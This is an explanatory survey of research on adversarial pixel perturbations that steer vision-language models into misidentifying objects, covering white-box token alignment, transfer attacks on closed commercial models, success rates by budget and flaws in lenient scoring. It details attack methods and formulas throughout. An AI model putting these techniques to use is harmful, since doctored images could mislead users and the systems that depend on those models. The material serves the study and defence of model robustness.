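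Two pictures are too few to establish a rule, and de Senneville and colleagues give no success rates for them, but their larger experiment found a similar pattern. They edited the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL-4B directly, rather than the pixels, always at the same relative strength. The model gave the intended answer in 80% to 86% of cases for colour, material, shape and activity, but in only 43.8% for the name of the object. They attribute this gap to an object's identity taking up a large part of its visual tokens. If so, a perturbation has to move the tokens further to change the identity than to change the other attributes.

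### Replacing the main object, token by token

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar measured how small a perturbation can completely replace the source object. Their method, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), uses the position-by-position cosine loss described earlier. On Qwen3-VL, it averages that loss with equal weight over the four sets of vectors that the language model receives, which are the ordinary visual tokens and three sets from intermediate levels of the encoder. The loss needs no separate term for removing the source, because every token that moves towards the cat photograph's token at the same position loses some of the information it carried about the dog.

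TokRA keeps the perturbation within the budget ε without clipping by writing it as δ = ε · tanh(u). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the optimiser can change u freely while δ stays within ε. After 500 steps, Zhang and colleagues round the pixel values to whole levels and save the image without compression, at the resolution the model uses. They compute the gradients through the same model that later answers the questions. The resulting budgets therefore apply to white-box steering with a file that is not altered after saving.

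The test images come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into 102 categories by main subject and drew 469 pairs of source and target images. Some pairs are closely related categories and others have little in common. Each altered image faces four questions, in separate conversations so that no answer influences another:

1. What is the main object? The model must name the target.
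2. What does the image show, in one sentence? The target must be the main object.
3. Is there a cat (the target) in the image? The model must answer yes.
4. Is there a dog (the source) in the image? The model must answer no.

The strict test leaves out the one-sentence description, because the model is free to choose what it presents as the main object. The other three answers must all pass. Together the answers place every image in one of four states:

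| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Degeneration | At least one answer is not valid language |
| Source retention | The answers are valid, but the model does not confirm the target |
| Partial replacement | The model confirms the target, but names something else as the main object or still reports the source |
| Complete replacement | The model names the target, confirms it and denies the source |

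GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored the answers. It accepted synonyms but not broader or narrower terms, so "animal" would not count as naming a cat. The results depend on its judgments, which Zhang and colleagues did not compare with those of people. It is unlikely to misjudge answers to the yes-or-no questions, but somewhat more likely to misjudge whether a model has named the target.

Two models gave nearly the same results, although they use different vision encoders:

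| Budget | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |
| 16/255 | – | 72% | – | – |

As the pixel budget grows, the target appears in the model's answers well before the source disappears. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL's answers showed partial replacement for 42.4% of images and complete replacement for 38.2%. A lenient test that only looks for the target would count both groups, for a success rate of 80.6%, while a strict test would count only the complete replacements.

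A small share of the confirmations may not be caused by the steering. With a much weaker method at 1/255, Qwen3-VL still confirmed the target in 8.1% of pairs but almost never named it as the main object. Some source photographs may contain the target object in the background.

A budget of 4/255 keeps PSNR at 36 dB or above, and the volunteers who compared face photographs could not see changes of that size, although those changes were made with a different method. A change that people would probably have trouble seeing is therefore enough to make the model identify a different main object in more than a third of cases.

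Zhang and colleagues achieved a higher rate of complete replacement at the same pixel budget, 4/255, by changing which vectors the loss compares. Aligning only the three intermediate sets raised the rate from the full method's 38.2% to 50.1%, while aligning only the ordinary visual tokens lowered it to 12.6%.

TokRA gave no usable result on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, because the optimisation did not converge within 500 steps. This is only weak evidence that LLaVA-1.5 resists steering. Wang and colleagues targeted the model's output text instead, using pixel changes of up to 16/255, and it returned their chosen sentence in 98% of tests with the original question.

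### Two ways to do half the job

Zhang and colleagues also ran output-text steering on the same pairs, using a loss that rewarded the target's name as the answer to "What is the main object in this image?" The rate of complete replacement with this method stayed near 24% as the allowed pixel change grew from 4/255 to 16/255, while TokRA's rose from 38.2% to 72%. At 4/255, output-text steering did better than TokRA on that training question, but it did badly on free descriptions, and the model usually still reported the source when asked about it directly.

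The plateau may come partly from the stopping rule. Each run stopped as soon as the target's name became the model's top prediction, because further optimisation spoiled the language of the answers. A larger budget has no effect once a run has stopped. A method that kept optimising, with a safeguard for the language or several questions in the loss, might not level off at the same point.

Making a model produce certain words is easier than making it stick to a false claim. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bailey and others in which pixel changes of up to 4/255 made LLaVA output a fixed string with 94% success, but did not make it assert a false claim consistently.

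PA-Attack, a method built for disruption, has the opposite problem. It sometimes removes the source from the model's answers but rarely adds the target. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to aim at a target image. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images for which Qwen3-VL's answers denied the source rose from 7.5% to 30.9%. The answers named the target for fewer than 1% of images, and the rate of complete replacement stayed at zero.

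PA-Attack's loss also compares encoder vectors position by position, so position matching alone does not explain TokRA's success. But PA-Attack uses only the encoder's last layer and omits the intermediate sets that contributed most to TokRA's success. Its step size is also 4/255, the entire budget at ε = 4/255, so it cannot make fine adjustments.

### Video

Even smaller pixel changes worked on video. Zhang and colleagues tested 128 pairs of five-second clips on Qwen3-VL, which samples frames from a clip and encodes them two at a time. TokRA optimises a separate perturbation for each two-frame group. With a budget of 1/255, complete replacement reached 35.9% and the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of pairs. At 2/255, these rates rose to 63.3% and 90.6%. On photographs, a budget of 1/255 produced almost no complete replacements.

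It is unclear why videos are so much easier to steer than photographs. The larger number of visual tokens seems to explain little of the gap. Each extra group of frames adds 448 tokens, but going from 896 to 4,480 tokens per clip raised complete replacement at 2/255 only from 57.8% to 60.9%. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the clips and photographs come from different collections and cover different categories.

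The result depends on controlled conditions. TokRA alters only the frames that the model will sample, so a system that samples at another rate may pick unaltered frames. Zhang and colleagues stored the frames losslessly and did not test re-encoding, which could easily erase pixel changes of a single level.

### Blended descriptions

When the visual tokens carry traces of both images, the model tends to describe one coherent scene with elements of each rather than report a conflict. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. They steered a film scene towards a clip of someone peeling potatoes, using a pixel change of 1/255. Qwen3-VL described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, as in the target clip, but it also described the outdoor setting and watermark from the film. Asked for the main object, it said "banana", which appears in neither clip. When they steered a cat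 video towards a cooking clip, the output described someone pouring and scraping sauce in a kitchen with the red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video.

Blending also occurs in images that pass the strict test. When a dog photograph was steered towards a cat at 4/255, Qwen3-VL named the cat, confirmed it and denied the dog, so the image counts as a complete replacement. But the model's detailed description had the cat lying on the sunlit stone steps where the dog had been. The strict test's three questions are only about the main object. The rates of 38.2% and 72% therefore measure how often the target object replaces the source object, and the rate for whole scenes could be much lower.

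A blended answer can mislead as effectively as a complete replacement, because it reads like an ordinary description and the details kept from the source match what a person sees. Someone who checks the photograph will find the steps and the sunlight, which may make the cat more believable. A larger budget does not always remove the blend. With TokRA, about a quarter of the videos stayed in partial replacement at the larger budgets, and with output-text steering about half did.

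## Why stronger steering tends to leave visible shapes and textures

With white-box access, a budget of four levels can be enough to make a model identify the main object in a photograph as something else. Without access to the weights, researchers commonly allow 16 levels, and faint outlines or patterns from the target picture often appear in the result. The explanation has four steps and depends on the idea of a direction in an image. A direction is a pattern of changes across all the pixel values, such as a little lighter here and a little darker there, whatever the size of those changes.

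1. A model's interpretation shifts most along the image directions to which the model is sensitive.
2. Many of those directions belong to one model and mean nothing to people.
3. The directions that different models share are largely the shapes and textures of real objects.
4. Steering that must work across models therefore draws on shapes and textures, which people can also see.

The most disputed step is the claim that shared directions are largely shapes and textures. The arithmetic for the rest is simple.

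### A linear example

Suppose a model takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, a common input size for CLIP encoders. With three colour values per pixel, that makes d = 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. Suppose also that the model reports a cat whenever a score is high enough, and that the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d

Every weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d. The best perturbation within a budget of ε raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of the d values then adds ε/√d to the score, so the total effect is:

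d × ε/√d = ε√d ≈ 582ε

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability. Most of the contributions cancel, so the noise typically changes the score by only ε. The fitted perturbation is therefore about 582 times as effective as noise that looks much the same. When ε is four levels, the fitted perturbation moves the score by about 2,328, while noise typically moves it by 4.

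The same perturbation has less effect on a second model whose weights have the same magnitudes as the first model's but match their signs on only 62.5% of the values. On the other 37.5%, the perturbation pushes the second model's score the wrong way. The net effect is 62.5% − 37.5% = 25% of the effect on the first model, so ε has to rise from 4 to 16 levels to match it.

| Weights that agree in sign | Effect that carries over | ε needed to match 4 levels on the first model |
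|---|---|---|
| 100% | all | 4 |
| 75% | one half | 8 |
| 62.5% | one quarter | 16 |
| 55% | one tenth | 40 |
| 50% (chance) | none | no budget is enough |

Using more models can reduce the perturbation needed to steer an unknown one. Suppose the 62.5% arises because every model follows one common pattern of signs on 75% of the values and has the opposite sign on the rest, which are chosen at random for each model. Two models then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A perturbation that follows the common pattern, rather than one model's own weights, keeps half its effect on any of these models, so 8 levels are enough instead of 16. In this example, that is the smallest perturbation that will steer an unknown model. Averaging the weights of many models reveals the common pattern, because the random departures cancel.

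Unlike the network in the example, real networks are not linear. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that they behave linearly only near a given image. The best direction therefore changes as the pixels change, and PGD has to recompute it at every step. Real weights also differ in size, and if two models agree mostly where the weights are large, a smaller increase in ε would be enough. The example's biggest omission is spatial structure, so the common pattern could look like static just as well as a cat. The arithmetic explains why steering across models takes larger changes, but finding out what those changes look like requires experiments on real models.

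### Sensitivity is not the same as amplification

Almost by definition, a model's interpretation shifts most along its most sensitive directions. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that the network tends to dampen these directions from layer to layer rather than amplify them.

Many of a network's layers multiply a vector by a matrix. A singular value decomposition breaks such a layer down into separate input directions, each with a singular value, the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks anything along that direction. In one experiment, researchers perturbed 100 photographs with an existing method that pushes a model's internal features away from their original values in any direction. They measured how much of each feature vector lay along the ten directions that a layer amplifies most and the ten it suppresses most. In two types of layer, the perturbation moved the features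 towards the suppressed directions, while their alignment with the amplified directions stayed the same or fell. Attention layers showed no such trend.

A perturbation can apparently change a model's answer by moving information into directions that the next layer suppresses. Perturbations designed to do this degraded Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions much more than perturbations that pushed features towards the directions the layer amplifies. So a model can be very sensitive to a pixel change that its individual layers mostly suppress.

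This result provides little evidence about whether a model can be steered to a chosen answer, because all the tests were untargeted. Losing information can stop a model from describing a dog correctly, but that loss alone cannot make it describe a cat. The researchers had white-box access and did not test transfer. Their limits on pixel changes ranged from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, and an ordinary image file cannot store a change of half a level. The link between suppressed directions and vulnerability is also weak. The share of layers with an almost completely suppressed direction was slightly higher in LLaVA-1.5 than in Qwen2.5-VL (27.7% against 24.9%), yet the new method's improvement over older methods was largest on Qwen2.5-VL.

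### Perturbations that fit only one model

There is good evidence that many sensitive directions are each specific to one model. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows a picture of a piano that was perturbed to match a target picture of a horse. The two pictures matched on the surrogate encoders, but GPT-5 still described a piano.

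Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common such failures are among nearly identical networks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then trained four more copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They perturbed test images until the first network gave a chosen wrong answer and checked how far the average output of the other four had moved. As a yardstick, they used the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. If the shift was less than a tenth of that, the perturbation had hardly affected the other copies:

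| Budget | Successful perturbations that hardly affected the other copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful perturbations exploited a quirk of one set of weights, while at 8/255 almost all of them changed features that the other copies also used. The attacker had white-box access throughout and didn't try to make the perturbations transfer, so a larger budget alone was enough to shift them towards shared features. These exact budgets won't apply to VLMs, which take much larger images. Copies of one network trained on the same data also presumably have more in common than two VLMs from different companies.

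Perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network are fragile too. Crawford and colleagues made a set that fooled the first network without changing the other copies' answers. After a random combination of small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes, 86% of these images went back to their original label, whereas 95% of images with ordinary perturbations kept the false one.

A perturbation made on one network looks like noise to people and to other networks. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) made perturbations on one classifier and ran them through another without the photographs. The second classifier identified the original object about 5% of the time, which is chance for 20 classes.

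Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) encountered the same problem in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They averaged the gradients of up to 30 ordinary classifiers, which is a way to fool all of them at once. With a standard optimiser, the gradients conflicted more as the number of models grew, until the average was close to zero and the optimisation stalled. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the gradients of ordinary models are mostly meaningless and point in random directions. They avoided the stall with optimisers that favour directions on which the models agree.

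### What many models have in common

Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations to cancel out the quirks of individual ones. For each of 200 photographs from 20 classes, they made ten untargeted perturbations with each of 270 classifiers, adding slightly different random noise to the photograph each time, and averaged all 2,700. The averages showed recognisable objects, such as the outline of a shark. Participants who saw only an average, scaled up to make it visible, picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases.

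The averaged perturbation shows the object from the original photograph with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark. Menn and colleagues also split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. At a strength of about five levels, the object part cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. The background part covered a larger area but cut accuracy only to between 61% and 69%.

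This is strong evidence that removing an object across models relies on its visible shape. The evidence about adding an object is more limited. When Menn and colleagues steered a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange and strengthened the stripes. Steering a hen towards "cock" made the crest larger and redder. But they deliberately chose closely related pairs, where there is one obvious way to turn the source into the target and the shared pattern is clearest. For a pair such as car and snake, different networks add different features, and averaging tends to cancel them.

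Using a better way of combining models, Liu and colleagues found a similar trend for arbitrary targets, such as a cat, a ship or a deer. Perturbations built on larger groups of classifiers, up to 64, looked more like the target, although this observation comes from inspecting pictures, not from a test with participants.

For the encoders that VLMs use, the best evidence of overlap comes from Zhao, Du and colleagues, in *VCP-Attack*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference. They ran 1,000 images through eight encoders of the CLIP type and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each encoder's embeddings vary most. They then compared every pair of encoders on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same set of directions):

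| Directions compared | Average overlap between two encoders |
|---|---|
| The 10 with the most variation | 0.598 |
| The 10 with the least variation | 0.115 |
| 10 random directions | 0.0095 |

The main directions overlap a great deal, and the minor ones far less. This fits the idea that a perturbation transfers better if it changes the main content of an embedding instead of its details. Zhao and colleagues apply this idea by comparing images only along the main directions.

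However, the overlap is between directions in embedding space rather than pixel space, so it does not show that a person would recognise them as shapes or textures. One encoder's top ten directions account for only about 17% of the variation in another's embeddings. Even the minor directions overlap twelve times as much as random ones, so the encoders may share features that nobody would notice. All eight encoders also learned by matching images to captions, so some of the overlap may come from that training method.

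### From shoes to giraffes

Yao and colleagues used four methods to steer a VLM's interpretation of a photograph of shoes towards a picture of a giraffe, then amplified the perturbations to make them visible. The perturbation from CoA was noise with no recognisable content. AnyAttack's contained the outline of a giraffe, and M-Attack's contained giraffe patterns spread over the whole picture, including the background. PSI, the researchers' own method, works through a diffusion model, and its patterns lay mainly on the surface of the shoes.

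Across all the test images, the ranking on GPT-5 broadly fits the argument. CoA succeeded least often, at 9.6%, and the two methods with giraffe patterns succeeded most often, at 73.8% and 78.6%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a perturbation transfers better when it resembles the natural appearance of the target. But the shoes are a single example, chosen to illustrate their method, and the four methods differ in many other ways. AnyAttack's outline is easy to recognise, yet its success rate was 24.5%, about a third of M-Attack's, so resembling the target evidently isn't enough to make a perturbation transfer well.

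Noise can be easier to see than a recognisable pattern. At the same budget of 16/255, CoA's noisy images had a greater LPIPS distance from their sources than M-Attack's images did (0.258 against 0.209). Noise stands out on any smooth area, whereas a giraffe pattern can blend into the surface of a shoe. Steering across models is therefore visible for two separate reasons. The perturbation has to be larger because only part of its effect carries over, and it tends to contain parts of a real object, which people may recognise once the perturbation is large enough.

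Liu and colleagues' tests on commercial VLMs illustrate the effect of the perturbation budget. When they used twelve CLIP encoders as surrogates, GPT-4o mentioned the target cat for 58% of images at 8/255 and 99% at 16/255. They remark that beyond 8/255 the source image gradually stops mattering and the task becomes generating a picture of the target. This describes the trend well but exaggerates the effect at 16/255, where the source is still easy to recognise.

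People may also be slightly susceptible to such perturbations. Menn and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and others made perturbations using several networks at once and showed people the images for 60 to 70 milliseconds. The participants' accuracy fell by about 10%.

### Shape, texture and the wording of the question

If shared directions are shapes and textures, VLMs must rely on both. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested this with 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with elephant skin. They counted how often a model named each, and defined shape bias as:

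shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People went by shape rather than texture 96% of the time. The figure was 22% for ResNet-50, an older image classifier, and about 60% for a CLIP encoder that many VLMs use. The VLMs ranged from about 53% to 74% on multiple-choice questions, so they went by shape more often than texture, but used texture far more than people do.

Gavrikov and colleagues then changed only the text. They asked models to identify the shape or the texture, and used a language model to search for prompts that shifted the answers further. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Since the images were the same, the visual tokens must have contained both cues, and the vision-language model's language component must have determined which one was reported. In three models whose confidence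 the researchers could examine, nearly all the confidence went to one option, as if the other cue were absent.

This complicates the claim about sensitive directions, because a model's sensitivity depends on the question as well as the image. A perturbation that adds cat fur to a dog might work when the question is about surfaces and fail when it is about outlines. The experiment also suggests a way to limit visible changes. VLMs give texture more weight than people do, so changing the texture while leaving every contour in place might shift the model's answer, and a person would still see a dog. The textures in these images were obvious, so the experiment doesn't show how faint such a texture could be. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rely more on shape.

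### Predictive features that people cannot see

If models also share features that people cannot see, steering that works across models need not leave anything recognisable in the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave strong evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers do share such features.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Take a task with two classes and let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for anything else. A feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

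average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still matches the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it helps a classifier on ordinary photographs but a small perturbation can reverse it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that, when isolated, robust features have distinguishable edges and meaningful combinations of colour, while non-robust features look like noise.

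Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both raise accuracy. To test whether networks learn non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They took each training image, say a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier answer "cat".
3. They labelled the image "cat", although people still see a dog.
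4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version, the new class was chosen at random. In the other, it followed a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. Under the fixed rule, the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer, and a classifier that learned only from them would call every real dog a cat.

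| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the perturbations must have contained information about real cats that people did not notice. Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share invisible features. They trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50 perturbations fooled most often, as one would expect if the explanation is right.

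Crawford and colleagues confirmed the connection by repeating the experiment with perturbations that barely affect other copies of the network. Accuracy with random classes fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, close to chance. Perturbations that exploit the quirks of one network contain almost no information about the target class, unlike those that transfer to other copies.

The shared information may still be meaningful to people. A feature is non-robust if a small change can easily reverse it, whether or not people can recognise it. Tiger stripes at a strength of two levels would be non-robust, because another two levels would erase them, but anyone would recognise them if they were stronger. Menn and colleagues suggest that the mislabelled images taught the classifiers faint features of this kind, and they call this a partial explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes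 a similar position. It distinguishes small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with recognisable features from patterns that are artefacts of the dataset, and argues that non-robust features are easier to interpret than perturbations make them appear.

Neither reply rules out shared features that stay meaningless at any strength. For example, two networks trained on the same photographs could both learn artefacts of that dataset. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. Their networks also learned a handful of classes from a shared set of images, so VLMs trained on different collections of captioned pictures may not share invisible features to the same degree.

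The claim that shared directions are largely shapes and textures is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that models share features which predict what is in an image, and that many of these features become recognisable when a perturbation combines enough models or grows large enough. The argument about size holds either way. As long as the models' directions overlap only partly, a perturbation loses some of its effect when transferred between models and has to be larger, whether it looks like an object or like noise. The argument does not rule out a direction that most VLMs share, that strongly changes their answers and that people cannot see. If someone found one, steering across models could be both strong and faithful.

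## Pixel changes that must work on a model their maker cannot inspect

Anyone who wants to steer a closed commercial model can compute gradients only through surrogates, so the method has to find changes that carry over. Most such methods start from one objective, which *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* gives in a general form:

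minimise Σⱼ Wⱼ · Lⱼ(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(t)) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here fⱼ is the j-th surrogate encoder, Wⱼ is its weight, and Lⱼ measures how far the altered image's vectors are from those of the target image t. The methods differ mainly in which vectors they compare and how many surrogates they use. Researchers have changed both since 2023, which has changed how the perturbations look.

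### One embedding from one surrogate

AttackVLM, the method of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), uses one accessible encoder, such as CLIP, and one vector for the whole image:

maximise similarity(f(x + δ), f(t))

The target can be a phrase or a picture. Pictures worked better, and most later methods use them.

Pixel changes made using a surrogate model transfer well if the closed model contains the surrogate's encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which have different language models but can share a CLIP encoder. Changing pixel values by at most 4/255 to spoil LLaVA's captions also spoiled OpenFlamingo's, lowering its caption score to 8.3. When OpenFlamingo used adversarially trained encoders instead, it scored between 65 and 78 on the same images.

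A commercial model may have a quite different encoder, and then the choice of surrogate matters a lot. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran AttackVLM with several CLIP encoders. Attacks using a small encoder steered GPT-4o in 5.3% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 4.8%. Those using a much larger one steered GPT-4o in 39.7% but Claude 3.5 in only 0.3%.

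One possible reason is that models attend to different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared the 20% of image patches that received the most attention in each model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap among a SigLIP encoder and two CLIP encoders was 0.10 to 0.16, close to the roughly 0.11 expected by chance. However, attention maps are only an indirect measure of which patches affect a model's answer.

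### Matching crops across several surrogates

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined perturbations that had failed on commercial models. The changes were spread almost evenly over the range of allowed values, like random noise, and contained little detail from the target. The models sometimes detected something odd without recognising the target. Depending on the method, vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract" made up 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers to failed images and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's.

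Their own method, M-Attack, cuts a random part out of the altered picture at every step, enlarges it to full size and compares that crop with the target:

maximise the average over surrogates j of cos(fⱼ(crop of x + δ), fⱼ(t))

Many different crops have to resemble the target, so the perturbation cannot rely on one arrangement that spans the whole picture. The crops overlap most near the centre, so details of the target build up there. Surrogate encoders that divide the picture into small patches contribute fine detail, while those with larger patches preserve the overall structure.

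The tests support this explanation. Comparing whole pictures brought the altered image closest to the target on the surrogates but gave the lowest success rate on commercial models, as expected if the perturbation had fitted quirks of the surrogates. Cropping the altered picture produced most of the improvement, and cropping the target as well added little. Using one surrogate instead of several cut performance by about 40%.

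With a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95 of 100 images with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and on 94 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't help because it happens in text, after the same kind of vision component has already processed the picture. Claude 3.5 was much harder to steer. They also tried smaller budgets:

| Budget | Average change per value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o, all target keywords present |
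|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2.3 levels | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| 8/255 | 4.3 levels | 82% | 46% | 5% | 12% |
| 16/255 | 7.7 levels | 95% | 78% | 29% | 13% |

For GPT-4o, a budget of 8/255 was enough for most of the gain. Doubling it to 16/255 added 13 points to the success rate but hardly changed how often the description contained everything in the target. The larger budget mattered much more for the other two models.

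M-Attack also changed the pictures slightly less than AttackVLM under the same cap, by an average of 7.7 levels compared with about 9. It seems to steer better because of what its perturbation contains rather than its size. The size of its advantage is uncertain because, at the same scoring threshold, Li and colleagues measured a 2% success rate for AttackVLM on GPT-4o, while Jia and colleagues measured 20% to 70%, depending on the surrogate.

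### Matching groups of patches

Because a single embedding loses much of the local detail, FOA-Attack, the method that Jia, Gao and colleagues propose, also uses the vectors for individual patches. Neighbouring patches often have similar vectors, so the method sorts them into a few groups and represents each group by its average. It then looks for the cheapest way to match the groups in the altered picture with those in the target, a calculation known as optimal transport:

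L = 1 − cos(X, Y) + η · Σ C_ab · π_ab

X and Y are the embeddings of the two whole pictures. C_ab is the dissimilarity between group a in the altered picture and group b in the target, and π_ab is the share of a that the method matches with b. The constant η weights the local part. The matching ignores position, so a cat's ear in one corner of the target can pair with a region anywhere in the altered picture. TokRA compares tokens at the same position, which makes sense only if the maker knows how the final model divides up the picture.

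Under a stricter scoring rule than the M-Attack paper used, FOA-Attack succeeded 75.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 11.9% on Claude 3.5, compared with 60.3% and 6.0% for M-Attack. The comparison is not quite equal, because FOA-Attack tries again with a finer grouping if the first one fails. In a smaller test on 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on 73%, while FOA-Attack succeeded on 76% with a single grouping and 81% after the second attempt. Matching patches may therefore account for only part of the gain.

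Jia and colleagues say their images have minimal visible artefacts and that the noise from M-Attack and AnyAttack is more noticeable. They also find their own perturbations more structured and closer in content to the target. They base these judgements on example images, and their main comparisons all use a perturbation limit of 16/255.

### A network that produces the noise

The methods above run a new optimisation for every picture. AnyAttack (2025) does most of the computation in advance by training a network on 400 million images. The network turns a target picture into noise, and it is trained so that adding this noise to an unrelated picture makes that picture's embedding match the target's. Training needs no labels because any picture can serve as a target. Training on so many pictures should favour patterns that work on many source pictures, which is different from working on many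 models.

The network creates the noise from the target alone, so it cannot hide the pattern in the fur or foliage of a particular source image. This may be why the results look alike. Li and colleagues describe them as "template-like" and easy to notice. They were promoting a rival method, but viewers in the human study described earlier agreed with them.

AnyAttack's success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In the same tests as M-Attack, it succeeded on GPT-4o 5% of the time at 4/255, 13% at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

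### A lenient score does not show that the interpretation was replaced

The success rates above 90% come from comparing captions. The commercial model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a second language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success.

The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme but different descriptions. A score in that range doesn't even require the same main subject. Jia and colleagues show how much the threshold matters, using 1,000 images on GPT-4o at 16/255:

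| Minimum score | Meaning on the judge's scale | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 40.8% | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with details missing or a different perspective | 8.2% | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and same core meaning | 1.8% | 38.8% | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | Highly related to nearly identical | 0.0% | 4.7% | 11.2% |

AnyAttack loses four fifths of its successes when the required score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so most of the pictures that passed at 0.3 had only made GPT-4o mention something related to the target. Requiring 0.9 is probably too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph may score below that.

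The keyword test in the M-Attack study is further evidence of this. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords for 82% of the pictures, but 95% passed the similarity test. So at least 13 of the 100 pictures counted as successes even though their descriptions contained none of the keywords people chose for the target.

Even with a high threshold, a perturbation could pass while the model still describes the source object, because the instructions tell the judge not to lower the score much when one description contains extra information that does not contradict the other. For example, "A cat and a dog on a lawn" could score well against "A cat on a lawn". None of these caption tests includes asking the model whether it still sees the source. In TokRA's white-box tests, that question made a large difference to the success rate. The effect could be larger or smaller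 for transferred perturbations.

A score of 0.5 is reasonable evidence that the target has become a main subject of the description. The 90% figures show only that a transferred perturbation usually produces a description somewhere near the target.

### Newer commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, repeated the older methods on 2026 models, with a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. They also tested a successor to FOA-Attack called IAU-FOA:

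| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| M-Attack | 28.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 34.0% | 58.1% |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6% | 77.6% | 82.2% |

Newer models are not always harder to steer. At the same threshold, M-Attack had succeeded on 60.3% of images with GPT-4o and 6.0% with Claude 3.5, so the order of the two companies has since reversed. Some of this change may come from the larger and more varied set of surrogates used in the 2026 tests.

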